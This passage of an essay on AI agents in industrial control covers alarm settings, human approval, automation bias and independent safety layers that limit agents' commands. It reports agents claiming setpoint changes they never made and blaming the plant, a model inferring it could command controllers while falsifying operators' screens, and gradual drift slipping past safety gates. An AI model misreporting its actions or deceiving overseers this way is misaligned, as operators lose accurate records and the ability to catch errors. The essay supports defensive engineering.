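where $L$ is the alarm setting and $h$ a small gap. With $L$ at 80% and $h$ at 2%, a tank's level alarm turns on at 80% full and clears below 78%. Acknowledging the alarm changes nothing in the tank. The alarm only provides information, and someone still has to decide what to do about it.

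An agent could cause harm by changing either number. If it raises the tank's alarm setting so that the alarm sounds with 3 cubic metres of space left instead of 8, the operator has four minutes to respond instead of 14. If it reduces $h$ almost to zero so that alarms clear sooner, ripples on the liquid may turn the alarm on and off repeatedly. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists nuisance alarms and alarm floods among the problems that affect how dependably operators respond.

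Software that silences the alarm altogether removes a layer of protection, even if it never controls a valve. Suppose the tank starts to overfill once a year, operators who hear the alarm stop it nine times in ten, and the automatic shut-off fails once in 100 demands. The tank then overflows about once in 1,000 years. With the alarm silenced, it overflows about once in 100 years.

A false display is worse in one respect, because it can lead the operator to cause an accident. If the screen shows 60% when the tank is 90% full, the operator has no reason to close the inlet and may open it further. In Booz Allen's tests, a model inferred that it could send commands to controllers while making the operators' screens show something else. The tests did not show that false readings had deceived a real operator.

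Only part of the risk is inherited, because a silenced alarm does no harm until something else goes wrong, and a shutdown system with its own sensor still works. But a silenced alarm, like an error in control code, can go unnoticed for months.

Few companies seem to have worked out where they are exposed in this way. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) summarizes a survey of AI in industrial cybersecurity in which 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. The survey's sponsors, two security vendors, had an interest in finding a gap, but even a figure several times higher would leave most companies without such a map.

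### The case for letting agents act

The strongest objection to this argument is that machines already act directly on physical processes, and that plants depend on them most when the danger is greatest. HSE lists automatically terminating hazards and blocking manual actions that might start one among the normal functions of a plant's control systems. An emergency shutdown system controls actuators directly, and nobody proposes that it should send recommendations to an operator instead.

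Familiarity also affects what people consider safe. Lebert, Nguyen and Sanghvi recall in *How Can You Trust Agentic AI?* (2026) that many observers were skeptical when digital fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, first appeared on commercial airliners in 1987. The three work for Booz Allen, which sells AI services. The comparison with AI is limited because engineers wrote the rules for those aircraft and could analyze them, which they cannot do with most learned models.

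Still, some learned controllers have done well near the process. The ENEOS agent has run valves for years, and Fadhili may be another example. According to the vendor, people or existing controls had been doing the work less efficiently in both cases.

Many control loops are also slow and tolerate errors. The house in Madrid stayed mostly comfortable while an agent directly controlled its floor-heating valves, despite unreliable Wi-Fi. Requiring a person to approve each of those valve movements would be excessive, even though a similar command could burst a pressure vessel elsewhere.

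Withholding control from AI agents also costs money. For a site that spends $1 million a year on cooling energy, the 9% to 13% savings that Luo and colleagues measured would be worth $90,000 to $130,000 a year. If agent control added a 2% annual chance of a $5 million accident, the expected loss would be $100,000 a year, and the owner would roughly break even. For an office chiller, that probability and that loss are both probably far too high, so the savings would easily exceed the expected loss. For a reactor, even a much smaller chance of an accident could outweigh the savings, and an owner should not trade deaths against electricity bills in this way at all.

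But the savings in the chiller trials came from a supervisory agent. An owner who lets an agent change setpoints but not operate the valves directly may therefore give up very little. The objection is stronger against owners who let agents only give advice, and at places like Yokkaichi, where the agent had no working regulatory controller to supervise.

### What should decide an agent's authority

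An AI agent's distance from the actuator is a rough measure of risk, standing in for factors that an owner can check directly. The most important factor is whether a protection system that shares no sensor, computer or password with the agent can act before the process reaches its limit. If it can, a bad decision by the agent causes a shutdown or some wasted energy. Otherwise, only the agent's reliability prevents an accident, and nobody can test a learned model well enough to rely on it alone.

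The owner should then consider what the worst permitted command would damage and whether anyone could repair it. The owner should also consider how soon an error would become visible, what the equipment does if the agent stops mid-task, how much of the plant's operating range the tests have covered, and who else could use the agent's connection.

| What the agent would change | Time to the limit | Worst result | Reasonable authority |
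|---|---|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint in an office | Hours | Discomfort and wasted energy | Change it within a fixed range |
| Inlet valve of the tank, with harmless contents | 20 minutes | A spill, if the separate shut-off fails | Move it directly, with no access to the alarm or the shut-off |
| Valve that controls the vessel's pressure | 20 seconds | A burst vessel | No control of the valve; advice on the pressure target |
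| Alarm settings for the vessel | None until another fault occurs | A burst vessel, with no warning | Propose changes for an engineer to test and enter |

The contents of the tank matter as much as the arithmetic. If it held gasoline instead of water, a spill could start a fire, and 20 minutes would no longer justify letting the agent move the valve. If distance from the physical process were the only criterion, the agent that edits the vessel's alarms would get more freedom than the one that fills a water tank, even though a mistake in the alarms could kill someone.

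## Whether human approval makes an agent's advice safe

An engineer who must approve every change to a vessel's alarms protects the plant only by recognizing and rejecting bad changes. The same is true of anyone who reviews an agent's advice. Requiring approval assumes that the reviewer has the time and skill to judge each proposal, information that did not come from the agent, and the freedom to refuse.

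Relying on human approval assumes that the agent cannot act without it, and many owners don't know whether that is true. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, surveyed industrial sites in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), 26% of the AI systems already in operation could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure whether another 26% could.

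### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias can lead an operator to overlook a rising tank level because the software did not flag it, or to open a valve because the software wrongly recommended it. Approval can catch only bad recommendations, because if the agent misses the rising level, there is no proposal to review.

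The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which drew on process plants and flight decks. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate, which are often the hardest. The operator has to watch for rare failures, although people are bad at watching a screen where almost nothing happens. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails, but the skill of running the process by hand fades without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

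Bainbridge also observed that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more information, the person cannot repeat the calculation and can judge only whether the answer seems acceptable. Luo and colleagues' chiller agent, for example, compared up to 100,000 combinations of settings in one step. A reviewer would probably approve a wrong answer that looked normal and might refuse a good one that looked odd. In Google's data centers, for instance, unusually cold water saved energy in winter.

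### How often people follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

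People notice some errors. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants who received advice on which way to maneuver followed it 75.3% of the time when it was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong. Showing more of the system's reasoning made no significant difference.

Explanations did little to offset inaccurate AI predictions in a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, reported in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant rated how urgently ten patients needed care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100%, even when the screen also showed notes on the patient's data that did not support the prediction.

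These results may exaggerate the problem for experienced operators. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much less of it. Many of the other participants were online workers with no stake in the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy trials, the cadets' odds of following it were about 61% lower than the public's. The difference may be due to training or to the kind of person who becomes a cadet.

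Evidence from control rooms is limited, and some of it shows people ignoring AI advice instead of accepting it. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 92 people, mostly engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. One of the four groups had an AI system that suggested procedures. Many in that group ignored it and used the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to it only when they were short of time. Others followed it but skipped crucial steps. For power grids, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports on a single pilot participant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that much of its guidance on human factors relies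 on data from other fields, such as aviation and defense.

An owner therefore can't look up how many bad proposals a plant's operators will catch. Until the plant has measured this, the experiments justify assuming that the operators will miss a substantial share.

### Reviewing 288 proposals a day

Suppose the chiller agent makes a proposal every five minutes, 0.2% of its proposals are harmful, and reviewers catch 80% of those. The number of harmful actions that still reach the plant is

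$$365 \times 288 \times 0.002 \times (1-0.8) \approx 42\ \text{per year}$$

At two minutes each, 288 reviews a day take $288 \times 2 = 576$ minutes, or 9.6 hours, for one agent at one plant. Google's operators asked to stop carrying out recommendations by hand, and careful review would have added to that work.

The 80% may be too high. If reviewers followed wrong advice as often as the participants in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, about 119 harmful actions a year would get through. They would also refuse about 71 good proposals a day, because those participants rejected nearly a quarter of the correct advice. Real operators would soon refuse fewer proposals, since only one in 500 is harmful, but they would then probably catch fewer of the harmful ones too. In visual searches, for example, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

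*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds the research on whether time pressure worsens automation bias inconsistent, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. But even if time pressure doesn't worsen the bias, a reviewer with ten seconds has no time to check a second instrument.

### Reviewing only the consequential proposals

The obvious remedy is to review fewer proposals and spend longer on each. SANS recommends human sign-off for safety-related changes. At the chiller plant, software might send a person only the proposals that start or stop a machine or move a setpoint by more than 2 °F. Suppose there are 14 of these a day. The agent would then have a supervisory role for everything else, making those changes without a person's approval.

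The result depends on how many of the harmful proposals are among the 14:

| What people review | Share of harmful proposals sent to them | Share of those they catch | Hours per day | Harmful actions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 288, for 2 minutes each | 100% | 80% | 9.6 | 42 |
| 14, for 2 minutes each | 90% | 80% | 0.5 | 59 |
| 14, for 10 minutes each | 90% | 95% | 2.3 | 30 |
| 14, for 10 minutes each | 70% | 95% | 2.3 | 70 |

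Reviewing fewer proposals saves time but lets more harmful ones through unless the remaining reviews get better. They may well get better, because if the selection included 90% of the harmful proposals, one in 27 of those selected would be harmful, which would give reviewers more reason to stay alert. Even if reviewers catch 95% of the harmful proposals they see, the selection has to include at least 84% of all harmful proposals to do better than reviewing everything.

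A rule that requires review only for large changes can easily miss a series of small ones. An agent that raises the chilled-water setpoint by 0.5 °F every five minutes moves it from 46 to 52 °F in an hour without triggering a review. The owner can prevent this by measuring each change from the last setpoint that a person approved. A proposal to leave the setpoint unchanged is harder to catch. Keeping the water at 50 °F may be harmless in the morning but leave a clinic too warm by mid-afternoon.

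To choose what to review, a company also needs a list of the agent's decisions that could harm the process. The survey sponsored by Nozomi Networks suggests that few companies have such a list.

### Independent information and the freedom to refuse

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can check whether it is coherent but not whether it is true. Language-model agents have reported setpoint changes they never made, so the reviewer needs readings straight from the controller or, better, from a gauge the agent does not use.

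*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a suitable arrangement for a power grid. A dispatcher checks the network every five minutes and receives a recommendation for relieving an overloaded line, with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation, or calculate the resulting power flows with separate software. Only the separate calculation tests the recommendation independently, because the explanation comes from the same system that made the recommendation. The calculation will still be wrong if it uses the same faulty measurement as that system.

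Explanations may help more when they direct people to evidence they can inspect themselves. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* supports this for chest X-rays. Another approach is to offer several options, so that operators have to compare them instead of approving a single answer. GridOptions does this with plans for relieving grid congestion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room.

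An operator's freedom to refuse an agent's advice depends partly on how much effort refusing takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. A control room has the same problem if operators can approve advice with one click but must write an explanation to refuse it.

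Operators may also doubt their authority, as the phone calls about stopping the agent at Yokkaichi suggest. An experiment with students cannot easily reproduce pressure from a manager who wants the energy savings, so this assumption has the weakest evidence of the four.

Approvals also have to come from the right person. One in five respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats had encountered attempts to deceive site staff with deepfakes. Plants often approve field changes by phone or radio once someone recognizes the caller's voice, which an attacker can now clone.

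### Losing the skill to run the plant by hand

A reviewer who rejects an agent's proposal has to know what to do instead, and so does an operator whose agent has stopped. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues tested this kind of takeover with 204 students in simulated air traffic control (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 2025). The software resolved conflicts between aircraft automatically for half of the students. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the students decided what to do. The software missed six of 30 conflicts in both groups.

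The students with full automation resolved about as many of the missed conflicts but took 12.1 seconds longer to do so. That delay would hardly matter for the tank in the previous section, but it would use up most of the 14 seconds available to the operator of the pressure vessel. The result gives some support to advisory roles, since people who keep making decisions are quicker to take over, but an agent that recommends a single action takes over more of the decision than software that only highlights aircraft. Students were also 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point their workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale.

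That experiment took an afternoon, too short to show how skill fades over years. An operator who joined the Yokkaichi plant after the agent took over may never have balanced the column by hand through a sudden snowfall. Aviation deals with this through practice. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must maintain manual flying skills and keep checking automated output.

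Many industrial practitioners don't know whether their sites could run safely by hand for long. In another 2026 survey, SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control systems. Only 15% said they fully could, 34% said they partially could, and 40% did not know, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Among the security chiefs SANS surveyed, 62% expected their plants to run temporarily on manual controls, and none expected a halt. The OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group, cited the 15% figure in a November 2026 report calling for more resilient infrastructure, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

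SANS asked about losing central control, so the figure does not show that AI has eroded anyone's skill. A plant with skilled operators may still have too few of them to work hundreds of valves for two days. The answers also vary by industry. In a SANS survey of water facilities, 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually. But 68% of respondents in the larger survey said that losing one or two veterans would delay their response to an incident or create severe risk. Those veterans may also be the people best able to recognize a bad proposal.

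### When approval is worth having

Human approval can be useful even when reviewers miss some harmful proposals. If they catch 80% of about 210 a year, 42 get through. That reduces harmful proposals by a factor of five, compared with the factor of up to 10 that HSE credits to an alarm and a correct operator response. This may be acceptable at an office chiller, where mistakes are easy to reverse, but not at the pressure vessel.

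Human approval works best when proposals are few and their effects are slow, as at the Kyoto brewery, where the brewmaster reviewed one temperature schedule per batch. It also adds little work where people already do the job. During the six-month advisory period at Yokkaichi, the operators who typed in the agent's valve settings would otherwise have worked out the settings themselves. The brewmaster and the operators all knew from long experience what normal operation looked like.

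The order of work matters as well. In a randomized experiment with trainee teachers, those who made their own judgment first were less susceptible to misleading advice, as *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before seeing the AI's answer. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback would raise average accuracy if the AI were right more than about 26% of the time:

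$$13.4\,q = 4.8\,(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.26$$

This calculation suits the chiller better than the vessel, because an average can hide a rare, disastrous mistake. Judging first also takes longer, so it is practical for 14 proposals a day but not for 288.

### How a plant can test its reviewers

If operators accept 99.8% of an agent's proposals, the agent may be excellent, or the operators may have stopped reading them. To find out, the owner can put wrong proposals into the review queue and have software block any that a reviewer approves. The Ohio State researchers recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI output, because results with a good system don't show how people cope with a bad one. The test should include subtle errors and run on night shifts and during busy periods. It also has to be fairly large, because if reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors,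 their true detection rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%.

The plant should also measure whether the agent makes its operators perform worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure from medical research that counts how often people change a correct initial judgment to a wrong one after seeing advice. The plant can have operators record their own setpoint before they see the agent's, then count changes from correct to wrong and from wrong to correct. Wenskovitch and colleagues' measures for grid operators would suit a simulator test, because they record how long the operator takes, how much equipment he or she adjusts, and how far the system remains outside its limits.

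Harmful proposals are harder to count among those that skip review. In the example where 90% of harmful proposals are selected for review, about 21 a year would still be among the roughly 100,000 that nobody reads. Auditing ten of those 100,000 at random each day would find, on average, less than one harmful proposal a year. Engineers would learn more by tracing each alarm, complaint or unexplained rise in energy use back to the proposals that preceded it.

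Manual operation needs its own test, with the agent switched off long enough for one shift to run the process and hand it over to the next. SANS advises testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*. Security chiefs in the SANS survey reported that only 58% of their planning exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to attend, while 83% required the company's IT security team.

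## Independent limits on what an agent may command

A safety layer is a check outside the agent that can refuse, limit or replace its commands. A person who reviews 288 proposals a day gets tired, but a short program can check every one the same way.

The idea of independent limits is older than learning agents. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce a general design in which a simple mechanism that engineers can verify constrains a complex one that they can't. The F-16's collision system only predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and performs one maneuver to prevent it.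 Engineers can test both functions thoroughly, regardless of who or what is flying.

The same separation helps a plant owner who retrains an agent. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes, although they still want some confidence in that controller. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) divides such a mechanism into a monitor that evaluates each proposed action, a fallback action, and a rule for when to intervene.

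Limits inside the agent are weaker than independent ones. Luo and colleagues' chiller software filtered its own proposals using the same neural networks that predicted energy use, whereas Google's two-layer verification added a check in the local control system. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to control a simulated nuclear plant and penalized it for breaking temperature limits. It broke them less often than the alternatives they tried, but a penalty discourages a bad command without blocking it.

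### Fixed limits on value, step and rate

The simplest safety layer compares each command with a few numbers. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes one for a learning agent that positions valves in buildings every five minutes:

$$u_t = \text{clip}\big(u_{t-1} + \text{clip}(a_t - u_{t-1},\,-10,\,10),\;0,\;100\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the valve opening the agent requests, in percent, $u_{t-1}$ is the last command carried out, and "clip" limits a number to the given range. If the valve is 30% open and the agent requests 90%, the valve opens to 40%. The last command counts no matter who issued it, so if a technician moves the valve by hand, the agent's next change is limited relative to the new position.

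With a speed limit of 10 points per step, the valve takes 50 minutes to go from fully open to fully closed, however urgent the reason. Any action that has to be fast therefore needs other equipment.

Control can also be poor within fixed limits. In the occupied house in Indiana, Mulayim and colleagues blocked every setpoint below 17 °C, whichever controller requested it. The occupants still complained of the cold, because a house can be uncomfortable at temperatures well above a safety limit.

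Where limits are enforced matters, because a language model might not follow an instruction in its prompt. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a coating machine through its existing control software, where an interlock that stops an operator's command also stops the same command from the agent. In *APEXA* (2026), which covers agents at a synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces X-rays), the control server runs five checks before any motor moves, including checks on the motor's range and speed. The model cannot bypass them.

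### Fourteen runs on a real air-handling plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested fixed limits with language-model agents on working equipment at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Their plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber that several research groups use daily. The agents could change setpoints by only one route, and on that route a safety layer checked each command in this order:

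1. Is this setpoint on the list for the current run?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the plant's limits for automated changes, which cover absolute values, step size, total change and waiting time?

If the command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back and logged it. It logged refusals too.

In eight runs, the agent had to use the humidity setpoint to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to use the supply-air temperature setpoint to warm the chamber by 0.6 ± 0.3 °C. Joo and Kim told the agent the goal, but it had to learn from refusals which setpoint it could change and by how much.

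The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and four of the temperature runs did so within about an hour. The two failed runs began with a chamber still warm from other users' experiments. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes, so neither shows whether the target was reachable.

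Of the 61 commands that reached the safety layer, it refused 25:

| What happened to the command | Number |
|---|---|
| Carried out | 36 |
| Refused: chilled-water setpoint, not on the list | 11 |
| Refused: setpoint of the drying rotor, not on the list | 3 |
| Refused: fan setpoint, not on the list | 1 |
| Refused: total change too large | 9 |
| Refused: single step too large | 1 |

The 41% refusal rate does not measure how many commands were dangerous, because the agents had to guess which setpoint they could use. According to the plant's own operating knowledge, the chilled water should also be changed together with the supply air. The limit on total change conflicted with the task too. Each 1 °C increase in supply-air temperature warmed the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so the permitted 3 °C raised it by about 0.5 °C, which was inside the band but short of the 0.6 °C the agent was aiming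 for. One run ended after the agent kept asking for more and was refused five times in a row.

The refusals show that an agent with a sensible goal will try every control that seems connected to that goal. Without the layer, all 25 commands would have gone to the plant.

The agents' reports were unreliable. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back. It twice detected that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant.

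Joo and Kim also checked the agents' factual claims against the evidence available at each turn. For GLM-5.2, an open-weight model used in most of the runs, 24% to 68% of the claims in each run were unsupported. The share was 4% to 19% for gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn. They conclude that the layer's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened.

These results come from one plant and a small number of runs. Nobody else wrote to the plant during those runs, so the third check was never triggered. The layer also could not respond to three hours of inaction, because it could only evaluate commands it received.

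### Falling back to a conventional controller

Refusing a command is enough if the plant is safe at its last setpoint. Otherwise, another controller has to take over. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for this in the 1990s. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes its three parts: an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler baseline controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and identifies the switching rule as the main difficulty. If the module switches too late, the baseline controller cannot prevent an accident.

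A common rule starts from the recoverable states, those from which the baseline controller can still keep the plant safe. The module switches before the plant could leave them:

$$d(x) \le v_{\max}\,\Delta t$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from the current state to the edge of the recoverable region, $v_{\max}$ is the fastest the plant can move and $\Delta t$ is the time until the next check.

The tank from the earlier example has 10 cubic metres of free space and fills at up to 0.5 cubic metres per minute. If the baseline controller needs two minutes to close the inlet, the tank is recoverable while at least 1 cubic metre of space remains. A module that checks every minute must take over when 1.5 cubic metres remain. One that checks every five minutes must take over at 3.5, so the agent cannot use about a third of the space. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent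 Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that computing the recoverable region cautiously also reduces the space the agent can use.

The module also needs a rule for handing control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. The paper's own design returns control to the learned controller and retrains it during operation. An owner who wants a frozen model would have to leave out the retraining. If control returns too soon, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the valves. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a gap between the condition for taking over and the condition for handing back, like the gap that keeps an alarm from flickering.

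Chiller plants suit this design because the old rule-based controller is still there and has run the building for years. The distillation column at Yokkaichi does not suit it, because only an operator could take over the column's two valves. A learning agent is often most valuable where no conventional controller does the job well, which is also where the fallback is poorest. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) offers a partial remedy. It replaces advance proof of the baseline controller with checks during operation, so an MPC controller or even a neural network can serve as the backup.

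### Invariant sets and learning inside them

A process can be within all its limits and already beyond saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but even with brakes that slow it at 1 g, it needs more than 330 feet to stop. With maximum deceleration $a$ and distance $d$ to the wall, the car is safe only if its speed satisfies

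$$v \le \sqrt{2ad}$$

The states that satisfy this condition form an invariant set, a region that some allowed action can always keep the process inside. For a process whose next state is $f(x,u)$, with permitted states $X$ and permitted actions $U$, a set $R \subseteq X$ is control invariant if

$$\text{for every } x \in R \text{ there is a } u \in U \text{ such that } f(x,u) \in R$$

A safety layer can then allow any action that keeps the next state in $R$ and replace any other action with one that does. Such an action exists by the definition of $R$.

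In *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) applied this to a simulated chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. The reactor had to stay between 345 and 355 K, and the agent could set the coolant anywhere from 285 to 315 K. The invariant set covered the whole temperature range but only some concentrations of the reactant. If the concentration was too high or too low, no permitted coolant temperature could keep the reactor within its limits.

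They first used the set in training. Each run started inside it, the agent earned a reward for staying inside, and the software returned the agent to the set whenever it left. In tests, the resulting policies left the set in 8.4% of runs on average, compared with 34.3% for policies trained without it. They then used the set in a supervisor that predicted the result of each action before the reactor received it. If the next state would be outside the set, the supervisor updated the policy, which then chose another action. If a fixed number of attempts failed, the supervisor used a known safe action from a table.

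One policy failed in 7.91% of 10,000 runs without the supervisor and in none with it. After learning from the supervisor's corrections, the policy failed in 0.02% of runs with the supervisor switched off. In principle, an agent could therefore keep learning on a live plant without endangering it, which weakens the argument for freezing every model.

The guarantee depends on knowing $f$. Bo and colleagues assumed an exact model of a process with two state variables, whereas the chiller agent worked from 50 measurements. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the usual methods do not scale well to complex systems and may find a set much smaller than the true one.

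Engineers can instead prove a property of one trained policy. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) does this for a heating and cooling policy in a simulated home, with a margin of about 2 °C. The proof applies to one set of weights, so each retrained version would need a new proof, whereas a filter outside the agent stays valid after retraining.

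If the set is too hard to compute in advance, software can simulate a backup action from the current state. Staying within the limits during the simulation is not sufficient. Hobbs and colleagues require two conditions:

$$\phi(t;x) \in C_A \ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi(T;x) \in C_b$$

where $\phi(t;x)$ is the simulated state after time $t$, $C_A$ contains the states within the limits, and $C_b$ is a smaller set already known to be safe indefinitely. For the car, $C_b$ means standing still in front of the wall. Without the second condition, a reactor that is slowly heating up could pass a 30-minute simulation and break its limit in the 31st minute.

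### Simulating each proposal before admitting it

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to check a language model's proposals. A check against written rules takes almost no time and catches references to a pump that does not exist or a forbidden sequence of steps. It misses a temperature setpoint that looks reasonable but the cooling system, already at full power, cannot reach. A simulation can catch that, but it takes longer, so the agent gets fewer attempts. Vyas and colleagues recommend telling the agent which limit it broke and by how much, and switching to an engineered fallback when its attempts run out.

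Rosenthal (2026) tested a simulation gate in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose purity targets for the top and bottom products of a simulated distillation column. A model predictive controller then adjusted the flows to meet them.

Rosenthal first compared the agent, without the gate, with the same kind of controller working alone toward fixed targets. The score was the accumulated deviation from the specification, and the table gives its 95th percentile over 16 operating points:

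| Task | Predictive control alone | With the agent choosing targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the specification from a distant starting state | 162.1 | 58.6 |
| Hold the specification when the feed changes | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The agent was better than the controller at reaching targets because the controller's linear model was poor far from normal operation. The agent was about ten times worse at rejecting disturbances, with a confidence interval extending to 16 times. A second language model was also worse at rejecting disturbances, by a factor of about two, but it completed too few of the target-reaching runs to confirm the agent's advantage there. Rosenthal did not test a nonlinear predictive controller, which might have removed that advantage.

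Some of the poor results occurred because the agent changed its target to follow the plant's drift. This happened in 6 of 10 runs when the feed increased by 20% at one operating point. As the bottom product became less pure, the agent relaxed the target. In one run, the impurity rose from 1% to 69%.

The gate works in four steps:

1. It copies the current state of the column into a second simulation.
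2. It runs that copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, the usual controllers and the current feed.
3. It tests the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and equipment.
4. It admits the proposal if all nine hold. Otherwise it keeps the last accepted targets and logs which limit failed and by how much.

At that operating point, the gate cut the median deviation from 6.40 to 0.49, close to what predictive control achieves alone. It limited the drift but did not reverse it. The gate let all the first small steps through because each was harmless for 30 minutes, so the last accepted target had already drifted by the time it blocked a proposal. Adding one instruction to the agent's prompt to clarify its goal stopped the drift in all ten runs.

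In 200 gated runs, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them for the same reason. The top product's specified purity and its upper safety limit were both 0.99, and after most feed changes the controller settled 0.00004 to 0.0006 above that value. The simulation therefore showed a violation even when the agent had made the correct proposal.

Still, 318 of the 590 blocks were useful because the gate replaced an off-specification target with the specification. In another 221, the target already matched the specification, so the block changed nothing. The other 51 ended the run because the gate blocked the first proposal and had no earlier target to keep. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended this way, although the agent behaved well there without the gate.

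Rosenthal proposes setting the target slightly inside the limit. A target of 0.989 would have left more room than the controller needed, though Rosenthal did not test this. An owner can find such conflicts early by having a new safety layer log its decisions for a few weeks, without enforcing them, while the old controller runs the plant. If the layer would often have blocked that trusted controller, the limits need revising.

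False alarms matter because people switch off equipment that interferes. The designers of the F-16 system ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues recount that one pilot expected pilots to turn the system off after a single unnecessary recovery. Plant operators with a production target might also turn off a safety layer that intervenes unnecessarily.

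### What a safety layer cannot catch

A layer that works as designed still allows some harm. Water at 52 °F and the lowest fan speed may each be acceptable in a building, but together on a humid day they could leave a clinic hot and damp, and a limit on each setpoint does not cover the combination. A limit on total change, like Joo and Kim's, catches the slow drift of one setpoint that a check on single steps would miss. On the mirror-coating machine, the coating can be wrong even when every command is permitted, so the researchers judge the finished coating separately.

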